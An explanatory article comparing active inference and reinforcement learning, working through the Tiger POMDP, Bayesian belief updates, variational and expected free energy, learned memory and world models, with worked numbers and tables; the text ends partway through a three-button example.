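# Active inference and reinforcement learning compared: hidden states, sparse rewards and missing reward functions

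## What problem do active inference and reinforcement learning both address?

Reinforcement learning and active inference are two frameworks for building agents that act under uncertainty. A reinforcement learning agent tries to collect as much reward as possible, where reward is a number assigned to what happens at each step. An active inference agent has a probabilistic model of its world and a description of the observations it prefers. It chooses actions that it predicts will lead to those observations and help it learn about what it cannot see. Reinforcement learning belongs mainly to computer science. Karl Friston and others in theoretical neuroscience developed active inference as an account of how brains work, and researchers have since applied it to artificial agents.

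Researchers disagree about how different active inference and reinforcement learning are. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, write that the two have "fundamentally different objectives". Milosevic, Hinrichs and Scherf (2026), in *Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process*, place active inference within modern reinforcement learning, at least for agents that can react to what they observe. Much of the disagreement comes from different uses of the term "reinforcement learning", and some from different uses of "policy".

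### A world the agent cannot fully see

Both frameworks start with an agent that acts in steps. At each step the world is in some *state*, meaning everything about the current situation that affects what happens next. The agent takes an *action*, the state may change, and the agent receives an *observation* from its sensors. In reinforcement learning it also receives a *reward*, a single number that can be negative. The *horizon* is the number of steps over which rewards count. If the horizon is infinite, a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 keeps the total finite by multiplying a reward k steps away by γᵏ. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) also interprets 1 − γ as the chance that the run ends after any given step.

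When the agent can see the state, the problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each action in each state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend on the current state and action but not on earlier ones.

In a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), the agent cannot observe the state directly. The model adds a set of possible observations and the probability of each, given the last action and the state it led to. The agent still aims to maximise expected discounted reward, but it now has to act on a *belief*, a probability distribution over the hidden states given everything it has observed and done so far.

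Kaelbling and her co-authors illustrate this with the Tiger problem. An agent stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a large reward behind the other. The agent can open the left door, open the right door, or listen.

- Opening the correct door pays 10. Opening the tiger's door costs 100.
- Listening costs 1 and leaves the tiger where it is. The agent hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time and on the wrong side 15% of the time.
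- After the agent opens a door, the problem resets and the tiger goes behind either door with equal probability.

An agent with no idea where the tiger is can expect to lose 45 by opening a door, the average of +10 and −100. Listening loses 1. With one step left, opening a door beats listening only if the agent is at least 90% sure that the tiger is behind the other one. One growl makes it only 85% sure, but two from the same side make it about 97% sure. Over a long run, the best behaviour is to listen until one side leads the other by two growls, then open the opposite door. Kaelbling and colleagues find that the required lead rises to five if listening is right only 65% of the time.

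The agent listens because listening leads to more reward later, and nothing in the POMDP marks it as a special information-gathering action. Kaelbling and her co-authors point out that almost every action both changes the world and reveals something about it. For example, a robot that stops to ask the way loses time, while one that drives into a wall learns that the corridor is a dead end. The listening example counts against any argument that reward maximisers have no reason to seek information.

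### Reinforcement learning and its varieties

In their comparison, Sajid and colleagues take their definition of reinforcement learning from the textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, where it means learning which action to take in which situation "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". The learner is not told which action is right and has to find it by trying.

This definition rests on the *reward hypothesis*, which Sutton stated in 2004. It holds that we can treat any goal or purpose as maximising the expected running total of one number that the agent receives. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out when this is true. It starts with preferences over histories (sequences of observations and actions) and over gambles between histories. It proves that some reward function and discount reproduce those preferences if and only if the preferences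 satisfy five axioms.

Four of the axioms are the usual ones behind expected utility. The agent can compare any two gambles. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. Mixing both options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change which is better. And if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. These four axioms yield a utility for whole histories, but the reward at each step might depend on everything that came before it. The fifth axiom removes that dependence by requiring that adding the same first step to two different futures scales the gap in value between them by a factor that depends only on that step. This factor is the discount.

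So the reward hypothesis fails for goals that break an axiom. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that a reward function therefore cannot represent goals that are impossible to compare or measure on a common scale. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as a possible example.

The textbook definition covers very different methods. A *model-free* method learns from experience how good each action is in each situation, without a model of what the actions do. Q-learning, the best-known example, keeps a running estimate of future reward for every state-action pair. A *model-based* method has or learns a model of how the world responds and uses it to plan ahead. A *Bayesian* method goes further and keeps a probability distribution over possible models, which it updates with experience.

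The Bayesian version of reinforcement learning matters most for a comparison with active inference, because both assign value to information. According to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), its policies depend on the agent's whole state of information, including its uncertainty about the model. The value of an action therefore includes both the reward it brings and any later reward the agent can gain by using what the action reveals. The policy with the highest expected reward, counted this way, is the *Bayes-optimal policy*. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this policy usually collects less reward at the start than the policy of an agent that already knew the world, because it has to explore first. Computing it exactly is rarely feasible, so most planning algorithms that aim for it use approximations.

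Many claims about "reinforcement learning" hold only for the model-free kind. The review *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* states that reinforcement learning has no intrinsic mechanism for exploration and that designers must add one, such as ε-greedy choice, where the agent acts at random a small fraction of the time. This is true of Q-learning, but not of Bayesian reinforcement learning or of an agent that solves the Tiger problem exactly, which listens without any bonus for listening.

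Published comparisons vary in the same way. *Variability in Action Selection Relates to Striatal Dopamine 2/3 Receptor Availability*, a brain-imaging study, compared active inference with the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a model-free method that adjusts an action's value by the gap between expected and received reward. Sajid and her co-authors compared it with Q-learning with ε-greedy exploration and with a Bayesian model-based agent using Thompson sampling, which draws one model at random from the agent's belief and acts as though that model were true. Outperforming Q-learning is little evidence that active inference would outperform the Bayesian agent. Since Thompson sampling is itself an approximation, outperforming that agent would not settle how active inference compares with a Bayes-optimal policy.

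### Where active inference came from

Active inference grew out of the *free energy principle*, which Friston introduced about twenty years ago, according to *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (de Vries, 2026). The principle starts from the fact that a living thing must stay within a narrow range of states to survive. Friston expressed this as keeping *surprise* low, where surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability of an observation. An organism cannot compute its surprise directly, because that would require summing over every hidden cause that might have produced the observation. But it can compute an upper bound, the *variational free energy*. It can lower this bound by revising its beliefs, which amounts to approximate Bayesian inference, or by acting so that its observations match its predictions.

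In *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (2009), Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel used this idea to question whether a theory of behaviour needs reward. Their test case was the mountain-car problem, in which an underpowered car must first back away from its goal to gather enough speed for the climb. Their agent solved it without a reward signal. They specified a probability distribution over the states the agent should end up in, and the agent acted to make its states match that distribution. They still had to define success, but they did so with a distribution instead of a reward.

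The 2009 paper also answers an objection that the researchers kept hearing from friends and colleagues: an agent that avoids surprise ought to find a dark room and stay there. The paper replies that staying there avoids surprise only for a while, because dehydration and low blood sugar are surprising too. This explains why the agent would leave the room but not why it would look for information, and the paper suggests little more than random search for exploration.

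Later papers filled that gap. *What is value* (2012) compared active inference with MDPs and POMDPs and showed how prior beliefs could replace cost functions. In *Active inference and epistemic value*, Friston, Rigoli and colleagues (2015) split the score of a possible course of action into two parts, one for reaching preferred outcomes and one for gaining information. In *Active Inference*, Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues (2017) developed this into a full scheme for discrete states and time steps, with explicit update equations and a proposal for how neurons might carry them out, which is why they called it a process theory. Sajid and her co-authors compare reinforcement learning with the discrete formulation.

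### What an active inference agent contains

The *generative model* is the agent's own probabilistic model of how states change and produce observations. For Tiger, the tiger would be equally likely to start behind either door, it would stay there while the agent listens, and the growl would come from the tiger's side 85% of the time. These probabilities are the same as in the POMDP, and a model-based reinforcement learner can use them too, so having a model is not unique to active inference.

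Active inference replaces the reward function with a *prior preference*, a probability distribution over observations that gives higher probability to the ones the agent wants. The agent treats the payoff as another observation. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) describes such preferences as exponentiated rewards, so an outcome worth one unit more is e (about 2.7) times as probable. Under that conversion, the Tiger agent's preferences make finding the large reward e¹¹⁰ times as probable as meeting the tiger.

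Sajid and colleagues argue that this makes whether an outcome is rewarding a feature of the agent rather than of its environment. The distinction is less clear than it looks, because Bowling and colleagues explicitly allow for a reward that the agent computes from its own observations. Prior preferences also have the same problem with justice and mercy as rewards do, because a probability distribution puts every outcome on a single scale too. And someone usually has to choose those preferences. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas, 2026) treats specifying them as a key component of the framework because it shapes what the agent does, and the same is true of specifying a reward function.

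*Expected free energy* (EFE) is the score the agent gives to a possible course of action, and lower is better. Unlike variational free energy, which concerns observations the agent already has, EFE concerns observations it expects to have. Its *pragmatic value* measures how well the expected observations match the prior preference, and its *epistemic value* measures how much the agent expects to learn about the hidden state. In Tiger, opening the correct door has pragmatic value and listening has epistemic value. If the agent is also unsure of its model's parameters, such as how reliable its hearing is, another term called *novelty* lowers the EFE of actions that would reduce that uncertainty.

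In the 2015 paper, Friston and colleagues present this as resolving the conflict between exploring and exploiting, because the agent gathers information until there is none left to gain and then pursues its preferences. That order probably doesn't hold in every case. The two values add up to one score, so a strong enough preference can outweigh the value of more information while the agent is still uncertain.

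### Plans and policies

A *plan* is a fixed sequence of actions. A *policy* is a rule that picks each action from the current state, history or belief, so it can react to later observations. Active inference papers often call a plan a "policy", which makes them easy to misread. Friston and colleagues explain in the 2017 paper that their "policy" returns an action for each moment in time, whereas a standard policy returns an action for each state.

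Three steps of Tiger, without discounting, show how much this can matter. Under the plan "listen, listen, open the left door", the agent loses 2 points for listening and then opens a door it chose before hearing anything, for an expected total of −47. Every plan that opens a door has this defect, so the best plan is to listen three times, which scores −3.

One policy is to listen twice, open the opposite door if both growls came from the same side, and otherwise listen again. Both growls are right 72.25% of the time, both are wrong 2.25% of the time, and they disagree in the remaining 25.5%. The expected total is −2 + 7.225 − 2.25 − 0.255 = 2.72.

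An agent that scores plans can make up much of the difference by replanning. It takes the first action of its best plan, observes the result and scores the plans again. In this game it would listen twice and then, if the growls agreed, open the correct door with 97% confidence, as the policy prescribes. But it would still undervalue the game beforehand. If walking away at the start paid zero, an agent that scores plans by reward alone would leave, because its best plan scores −3, while an agent that scores policies would stay, because it expects 2.72. Active inference adds epistemic value to the score for listening, so an active inference agent might also stay if that value were large enough.

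The distinction also limits a result by Milosevic and colleagues, who show that minimising EFE is a convex MDP. This is a decision problem whose objective is a convex function of how often the agent visits each state and takes each action, whereas an ordinary MDP adds up rewards. Their proof is for *closed-loop* control, in which policies respond to observations, and does not automatically cover agents that score fixed plans.

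### Four points of comparison

On standard benchmarks, active inference agents often do about as well as classical reinforcement learning algorithms, according to *Distributional Active Inference* (2026). Where one agent does better, the cause may lie in the framework, but it may also lie in a weak baseline, a model that somebody built by hand, or the scale on which somebody set the preferences. The two frameworks meet on four matters where these causes need separating:

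- **Inferring a hidden state.** The Tiger agent has to combine several unreliable growls into one belief, and the question is which kinds of agent can do so.
- **Seeking information when rewards are rare.** If reward arrives only at a distant goal, an agent needs some reason to explore before it has ever received any.
- **Acting when nobody supplies a reward function.** Epistemic value remains when all preferences are equal, while a reward maximiser whose rewards are all zero has nothing to choose by.
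- **The cost of evaluating every plan.** Tiger has 27 plans over three steps and 59,049 over ten.

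## How does each keep track of a state it cannot observe?

The simplest agent for the Tiger problem reacts only to the last growl, so it is never more than 85% sure where the tiger is. Opening the door opposite the growl loses 6.5 points on average (0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100), so this agent does best to listen forever, losing 1 point per step. An agent that counts the growls from each side, and opens the opposite door once one side leads by two, gains about 1.1 points per step.

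### The Bayesian belief update

An agent with a model of the problem can combine its observations exactly. Let b(s) be the probability it gives to hidden state s. After it takes action a and receives observation o, its new belief in each state s′ is

b′(s′) = P(o | s′, a) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ P(o | b, a)

The sum is the *prediction* step, which updates the old belief to account for how the action may change the state. Multiplying by P(o | s′, a) is the *correction* step, which gives more weight to states that make the observation likely. Dividing by P(o | b, a), the overall probability of the observation, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

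Listening leaves the tiger where it is, so the prediction step changes nothing while the agent listens. Starting from 0.5 for each door:

- A growl from the left gives 0.85 × 0.5 for the left door and 0.15 × 0.5 for the right. Dividing by their total, 0.5, gives 0.85 and 0.15.
- A second growl from the left gives 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225 and 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225. The total is 0.745, so the belief in the left door rises to about 0.97.
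- If the second growl comes from the right instead, both products are 0.1275 and the belief returns to 0.5.

Each growl multiplies the odds in favour of its side by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, which is why opposing growls cancel.

The prediction step matters once the agent opens a door, because the tiger then moves to a random door and the belief has to go back to 0.5, however certain the agent was before. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, report that an earlier version of their algorithm left this step out by mistake, which gives a wrong belief whenever the state can change.

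### Why the belief can replace the history

The history grows with every step, but the belief in Tiger stays a single number, and the agent loses nothing useful by keeping only that number. The past affects the future only through the current hidden state, so the agent needs only the probability of each current state to predict what happens next. It can also compute its next belief from its present one and the latest action and observation. An agent that heard "left, left" and one that heard "left, right, left, left" both hold a belief of 0.97, so they have no reason to act differently. Statisticians call such a summary of the history a *sufficient statistic*.

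This allows us to rewrite the POMDP as a *belief MDP*, a fully observed problem whose states are beliefs. The reward for an action is its average over the belief, R(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) R(s, a). If the agent opens the door it thinks safer, that reward is −45 at a belief of 0.5, −6.5 at 0.85 and about +6.7 at 0.97. The observations supply the randomness. From 0.85, for example, listening leads to 0.97 with probability 0.745 and back to 0.5 with probability 0.255. The value V of a belief, meaning the expected reward from then on under the best behaviour, satisfies the same kind of recursive equation as in any MDP:

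V(b) = maxₐ [ R(b, a) + γ Σₒ P(o | b, a) V(b′) ]

Here b′ is the belief after observing o. Because the equation includes b′, the value of listening already accounts for how the agent could later use what it hears.

The drawback is the amount of computation required. Beliefs vary continuously, and Chattopadhayay and Halder note that finding an exact solution is PSPACE-hard for a finite horizon (so no efficient general method is likely to exist) and undecidable for an infinite one. Even storing the belief can take too much memory. If the hidden state consists of thirty yes-or-no facts, an unrestricted belief has about a billion entries.

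### Free energy as a bound on surprise

Active inference reaches its beliefs by minimising variational free energy, the computable bound on surprise. Sajid and colleagues derive it by writing the surprise, −log P(o), as a sum over hidden states and introducing a distribution Q(s) of some convenient form. Multiplying and dividing each term of the sum by Q(s) gives

−log P(o) = −log Σₛ Q(s) [P(o, s) / Q(s)]

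The sum is now an average under Q. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so

−log P(o) ≤ Σₛ Q(s) log [Q(s) / P(o, s)] = F

F is the variational free energy. Writing P(o, s) as P(s | o) P(o) shows what minimising it achieves:

F = KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s | o)] − log P(o)

KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are identical. Since Q appears only in the KL term, lowering F by changing Q moves Q towards P(s | o), the exact Bayesian belief. If the convenient form includes the exact belief, F is lowest when Q equals that belief, and F then equals the surprise.

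Writing P(o, s) as P(o | s) P(s) instead splits the same quantity into *complexity* minus *accuracy*:

F = KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s)] − E_Q[log P(o | s)]

Complexity measures how far the new belief has moved from the prior, and accuracy measures how well it explains the observation (E_Q is the average under Q). After one growl from the left, with a prior of 0.5, three candidate beliefs score as follows, in nats:

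| Belief that the tiger is on the left | Complexity | Accuracy | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | −1.030 | 1.030 |
| 0.85 | 0.270 | −0.423 | 0.693 |
| 1.00 | 0.693 | −0.163 | 0.856 |

Keeping the belief at 0.5 explains the growl badly. Certainty explains it best but moves further from the prior than one growl justifies. Free energy is lowest at 0.85, where it equals the surprise of the growl, ln 2. At later steps, the prior is the previous belief after the prediction step, so an active inference agent that can choose any Q has exactly the same beliefs as a POMDP planner.

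Larger problems require restrictions on Q. A common one is the *mean-field approximation*, which treats several hidden variables as independent and gives each its own distribution. Thirty yes-or-no facts then need thirty numbers instead of about a billion. But Q can no longer represent correlations between those variables. For example, a robot may know that it is next to its charger without knowing where either one is, and a mean-field Q cannot express that.

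The loss can be serious when the variables are the same state at different times. Suppose the Tiger agent infers the tiger's position at two successive steps together, after one growl from the left. The tiger has not moved, so it was either on the left both times or on the right both times. If two independent distributions leave any doubt about its position, they give some probability to the tiger having moved, which is impossible in the model, and the free energy becomes infinite. The free energy is lowest, at 0.856, when both distributions put the tiger on the left with complete certainty, so the agent would open a door after a single growl.

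Updating one step at a time, as above, avoids this, but the independence can return when the agent looks ahead. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) writes the agent's predictions as a product of separate distributions, one per future step. Each is correct on its own, but a growl predicted for one step doesn't make the prediction for the next more precise.

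### Reinforcement learning with an explicit belief

A reinforcement learning agent with a model can run the same Bayesian update and treat the belief as its state. *Convex Is Back* (2025) applies deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, to belief MDPs such as Tiger.

Chattopadhayay and Halder tried the same division of labour with GPT-4o, an older language model, choosing the actions. When the model saw only the latest growl, it opened a door at once in all 40 games of Tiger and won 32. Asking it to keep a belief in its own words changed nothing. When a separate program gave it the exact Bayesian belief, it listened 1.45 times on average before acting and won 38 games. With the correction step switched off, the belief stayed at 0.5, and the model was still listening when time ran out in 23 of 25 games.

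The test was small, and the win rate was only 84% in 25 further games with the exact belief. The researchers also didn't test the obvious alternative, a model given the full list of growls. So the result shows that this model needed help combining evidence, but not that an explicit belief works better than a complete record.

### Learned memory

Most reinforcement learning agents have no model for updating a belief, so they learn a memory instead. A recurrent network updates a vector h at each step from its previous value and the new observation, hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, oₜ). Training adjusts f, along with the rest of the agent, to increase reward. A transformer takes a window of past observations as input.

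In simple cases, a recurrent memory can encode the exact Bayesian belief. Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, take the logarithm of the Bayesian update. If actions only permute the states, without randomness, the update becomes linear, so a linear recurrent network can reproduce it. Listening in Tiger meets this condition. Each growl adds log 0.85 to the total for one door and log 0.15 to the other, and the belief can be computed from the two totals. Opening a door does not meet the condition, because the tiger's new position is random, but the memory then only needs to reset. If transitions are random with a small probability ε, a linear memory can still identify the true state with an error rate of the order of ε log(1/ε), which matches nonlinear filtering in the limit.

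The proof shows that a suitable memory exists, not that training finds it. Training the memory may not even be necessary. Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, froze the recurrent part of the network at its random starting values and trained only the layers around it:

- On 18 task settings from POPGym, a benchmark for memory, a frozen linear recurrent unit averaged 0.464 and a trained one 0.458. Another common design, the gated recurrent unit, did worse when frozen, keeping 88.7% of its trained score.
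- When the agent had to recall a single bit after a delay, the trained linear unit was perfect for delays of up to 512 steps and the frozen one for up to 256.
- In simulated robot control with either positions or velocities hidden, the frozen versions kept 95% (linear) and 92% (gated) of the trained versions' reward.

A random network mixes past observations into a vector that still contains the useful information, and the trained layers learn to extract it. Because the random network does not compute a belief, a good score on a memory task is weak evidence that the agent represents anything like a probability distribution over hidden states.

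In *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025), agents with seven kinds of memory played pairs of games that were identical except that one version hid part of the state. In the fully visible version, only the latest observation should matter, yet the agents' estimates of future reward also drew on much earlier observations. Unusual events early in a game could therefore disturb decisions long afterwards. An exact belief under a correct model does not have this fault, because observations irrelevant to the present state do not affect it.

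Forgetting at the right moment is hard too. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in mazes where each new signpost cancels the last, and in grids where coloured cubes jump to new places. Recurrent agents performed best. Transformers often failed at anything beyond simple recall, and purpose-built memory structures worked only under narrow conditions. Bayesian filtering handles outdated information in its prediction step, if its model allows for change. The same mechanism lets an agent infer that a goal has moved.

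Learned memory helps overall. In *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested two recurrent agents and a transformer on mazes, Battleship, robot control and other tasks. All three beat an agent without memory and fell short of one that received more information about the state. The researchers chose these tasks carefully because scores on other tasks can mislead. In several standard robot-control tasks, a recurrent agent with part of the state hidden outperformed a memoryless agent that saw all of it, so something other than missing information limited the memoryless agent.

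### Learned world models

A third kind of agent learns the model as well as the memory. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes such models as estimators of the belief and finds their advantage clearest in tasks that need long memory. The best-known family is Dreamer. Burchi, Dharejo and Timofte (2026), in *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set out its parts:

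- A recurrent network summarises the past in a vector h.
- A *dynamics predictor* gives a distribution p(z | h) over the next latent state z before the agent sees the new observation. This corresponds to the prediction step.
- An *encoder* gives a distribution q(z | h, o) after the agent sees it. This corresponds to the correction step.
- A *decoder* reconstructs the observation from h and z.

Training minimises the sum of the decoder's reconstruction error, −log p(o | h, z), and the divergence KL[q(z | h, o) ‖ p(z | h)]. The first term is negative accuracy and the second is complexity, so the sum is variational free energy. Dreamer modifies it by weighting the terms, ignoring any divergence below 1 nat, and training the predictor and the encoder at different strengths. It also predicts rewards, as an active inference agent would. The policy then learns to maximise reward from imagined runs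 of 15 steps.

Memory Maze, a set of 3D mazes, tests how well this works. The agent sees only what is in front of it and scores 1 point each time it reaches an object of the colour currently asked for, so it scores more if it remembers where everything is. Burchi and colleagues compare the model-free agent IMPALA with three Dreamer-type models, including DreamerV3 and R2I. R2I has a memory built for long sequences, and they also test their own addition to it, which keeps training the world model during each test episode.

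| Average score | 9×9 maze | 13×13 maze | 15×15 maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route to every target | 34.8 | 74.5 | 87.7 |
| Human player | 26.4 | 55.5 | 67.7 |
| IMPALA, 100 million training steps | 23.5 | 27.0 | 18.5 |
| DreamerV3, 100 million | 32.7 | 22.1 | 6.0 |
| R2I, 100 million | 32.5 | 45.9 | 20.3 |
| IMPALA, 400 million | 26.5 | 36.5 | 27.5 |
| R2I, 400 million | 33.7 | 60.1 | 42.0 |
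| R2I with learning during the episode, 400 million | 33.8 | 63.0 | 54.1 |

World models score higher than people in the smallest maze but lower in the largest. In the largest maze, DreamerV3 falls to a third of IMPALA's score with the same training, which shows that an agent can minimise something very close to free energy and still lose track of where it is. The objective defines a good belief, but the network still has to learn to carry information across thousands of steps.

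### Deep active inference

Active inference has the same difficulty when nobody can write the model by hand, and it uses similar tools. In *Deep Active Inference for Partially Observable MDPs*, van der Himst and Lanillos (2020) built an agent for CartPole, a game in which the player keeps a pole upright by pushing a cart left or right. The agent saw only images, so it had to infer positions and speeds.

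Its beliefs come from a *variational autoencoder*, a pair of networks trained to compress data and reconstruct it. The encoder turns the last four images into a mean and a variance for each of 32 latent numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the images from those numbers. A third network predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action. The free energy has three terms: the reconstruction error, the error in predicting the latent state, and a term that keeps the agent's choice of actions close to the one implied by its expected free energy. For simplicity, van der Himst and Lanillos replaced the divergence in the second term with a squared error.

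Dreamer's world model is also built around an encoder, a decoder and a transition network, and the first two terms of the loss have direct counterparts there. The main difference is that Dreamer's encoder receives a summary of the whole past, while the CartPole agent's encoder receives only the last four images. This makes Dreamer the closer approximation to Bayesian filtering. Four images are enough to estimate speed, but the agent would have no record of a signpost it passed five images ago. This is a limit of the 2020 design, not of active inference, which in principle calls for a belief based on the whole history.

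On images, the active inference agent performed about as well as deep Q-learning, which learned action values without building a state representation. When both agents observed the true state, the active inference agent did clearly better. So its advantage on CartPole did not come from inferring hidden states.

### Is belief-based inference distinctive of active inference?

Sajid and colleagues attribute the main contributions of active inference to its "pure belief-based scheme". They contrast an agent that acts on beliefs about states with one that acts on the value of states. This contrast is fair for Q-learning applied directly to observations, as with the agent that responds to each growl separately and should never open a door. But it doesn't hold for POMDP planning, because value there is a function of the belief.

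POMDP planning also predates active inference. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) credits Karl Johan Åström with showing in 1965 that belief states are sufficient. In 1997, *A Model Approximation Scheme for Planning in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* called the result well known and described keeping a belief as the standard approach. Kaelbling and her colleagues solved Tiger this way more than a decade before the discrete form of active inference appeared. Sajid and colleagues cite Åström for the POMDP and acknowledge that some model-based reinforcement learning works on beliefs.

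Reinforcement learning can also use variational inference, as Dreamer does. The frameworks differ in one older form of active inference, where the agent does not know its past actions and must infer them from what it observes, whereas a POMDP planner takes its own last action as given. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) explains that this older form draws on theories of movement in which people lack access to their own motor signals. In two navigation tasks, agents that had to infer their actions performed about as well as agents that knew them. Most current simulations now let the agent know its actions.

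In general, active inference requires the agent to hold a belief about the hidden state, which is optional in reinforcement learning. Comparing an active inference agent with memoryless Q-learning on a task with hidden states therefore tests whether having a belief helps, and a POMDP planner would pass the same test. Wei removes this confound by giving both agents the same exact belief. The agents then differ only in how they score their options and whether their planning accounts for what they will observe later.

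## What does each agent maximise or minimise when it chooses actions?

Two agents can hold the same belief about the tiger and still act differently, because they score their options differently. A reinforcement learning agent looks for the policy π with the highest expected discounted reward:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

An active inference agent looks for the plan with the lowest expected free energy (EFE), usually summed over the plan's steps without discounting. The designer chooses the units of reward, while EFE is measured in nats.

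### The formula and its two decompositions

For a single action a, EFE depends on three distributions. Q(s | a) is the agent's prediction of the hidden state after the action. P(o | s) is the probability of each observation in each state. C(o) is the agent's prior preference over observations. Many papers write this preference as P(o), which readers can confuse with the probability that the agent's model gives to the observation, as Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*.

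The EFE of the action is

G(a) = E[ln Q(s | a) − ln Q(s | o, a) − ln C(o)]

The average runs over the states and observations that the agent predicts, and Q(s | o, a) is the belief it would hold after seeing o. The first two terms together are a KL divergence with its sign reversed, so

G(a) = −E[ln C(o)] − E[KL(Q(s | o, a) ‖ Q(s | a))]

E[ln C(o)] is the pragmatic value, and the expected divergence is the epistemic value. The EFE subtracts both, so raising either one lowers the EFE.

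A second decomposition uses *entropy*, written H, which is the average of −ln(probability) and measures how uncertain a distribution is. The derivation takes three steps:

1. By Bayes' rule, Q(s | o, a) / Q(s | a) = P(o | s) / Q(o | a). The epistemic value therefore equals H[Q(o | a)] − E[H[P(o | s)]]. This is the uncertainty about the observation now, minus the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew the state.
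2. By the definition of KL divergence, −E[ln C(o)] = KL(Q(o | a) ‖ C(o)) + H[Q(o | a)].
3. Subtracting the epistemic value from this cancels H[Q(o | a)] and leaves

G(a) = KL(Q(o | a) ‖ C(o)) + E[H[P(o | s)]]

The divergence, called *risk*, measures how far the predicted observations are from the preferred ones. The other term, *ambiguity*, is the uncertainty that remains about the observation when the state is known. The two decompositions are equal when the agent's beliefs are exact.

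In Tiger, an agent with no idea where the tiger is expects a growl from either side with equal probability, so the entropy of the growl is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. If the agent knew the tiger's position, the growl would still come from the wrong side 15% of the time, so the entropy would be 0.423 nats. The epistemic value of listening once is the difference, 0.270 nats. A second listen, when the agent is 85% sure where the tiger is, has a value of 0.145 nats, and a third, when it is 97% sure, has a value of 0.035 nats.

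No reward function defined on states and actions can reproduce these numbers. The expected reward of an action is an average over the belief, so it changes linearly as the belief moves from one door to the other. An agent that is already certain of either door learns nothing by listening, so the epistemic value of listening is zero at both ends. An expected reward that matched those two values would also be zero for every belief in between.

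Removing terms from expected free energy (EFE) gives several older objectives. *Sophisticated Inference* (2020) places EFE on a range from optimal Bayesian design, which chooses experiments purely for information, to Bayesian decision theory, which maximises expected utility.

### Turning rewards into preferences

As a formula, the exponential conversion from a reward r(o) to a preference is

C(o) = exp(r(o)) / Z

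where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives ln C(o) = r(o) − ln Z. Since ln Z is the same for every action, an agent that maximises only pragmatic value over a single step makes the same choice as one that maximises expected reward. The conversion also works in reverse. *Active Inference with People* (2026), which uses EFE to choose designs for experiments, treats the log preference as a reward function.

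With Tiger's payoffs converted in this way and a belief of 0.5, the two actions score as follows, in nats:

| | −Pragmatic value | Epistemic value | Risk | Ambiguity | EFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listen | 11.000 | 0.270 | 10.307 | 0.423 | 10.730 |
| Open a door | 55.000 | 0 | 54.307 | 0.693 | 55.000 |

Opening a door has no epistemic value here because the tiger then moves at random, so the agent learns nothing about the tiger's new position from the outcome. The agent listens, as would a reward maximiser with one step left. The two actions differ by 44.27 nats, and epistemic value accounts for only 0.27 of that.

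That small share depends on the scale of the rewards. The conversion equates one point of reward with one nat of information, a rate the original problem does not specify. Dividing every reward by 100 before the conversion does not change how a reward maximiser behaves. For the active inference agent, however, the preferences then contribute 0.44 nats to the gap, while information still contributes 0.27. Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, write the scale as a factor λ in C(o) ∝ exp(λr(o)). This factor can change the ranking of plans when the score includes epistemic value, but they prove that it does not when plans are ranked by expected reward alone.

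Most reinforcement learning methods with an exploration bonus have a separate parameter for weighing reward against curiosity. Sajid and colleagues count it as an advantage that active inference has none, but they add that the precision of the agent's priors plays an analogous role. Since λ sets the precision of the preferences, someone who converts rewards into preferences still has to choose the trade-off.

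### Matching a distribution instead of maximising a reward

Reading a preference as a probability also suggests a different goal. Sajid and colleagues explain that a reward maximiser tries to spend all its time in the most rewarding state, whereas an agent that matches a distribution spends time in each state in proportion to how strongly it prefers that state. They acknowledge that some reinforcement learning algorithms also match distributions.

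In a simple example, an agent can press one of three buttons, once. Winning is worth 1 and losing 0, so its preferences are 73% for a win and 27% for a loss.

- **Button A** always wins.
- **Button B** sets a hidden switch at random, to "win" 73% of the time, and the result reveals the switch's position.
- **Button C** wins at random 73% of the time, and the result reveals nothing about any hidden state.

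| Button | Expected reward | −Pragmatic value | Epistemic value | Risk | EFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.313 | 0 | 0.313 | 0.313 |
| B | 0.73 | 0.582 | 0.582 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.73 | 0.582 | 0 | 0 | 0.582 |

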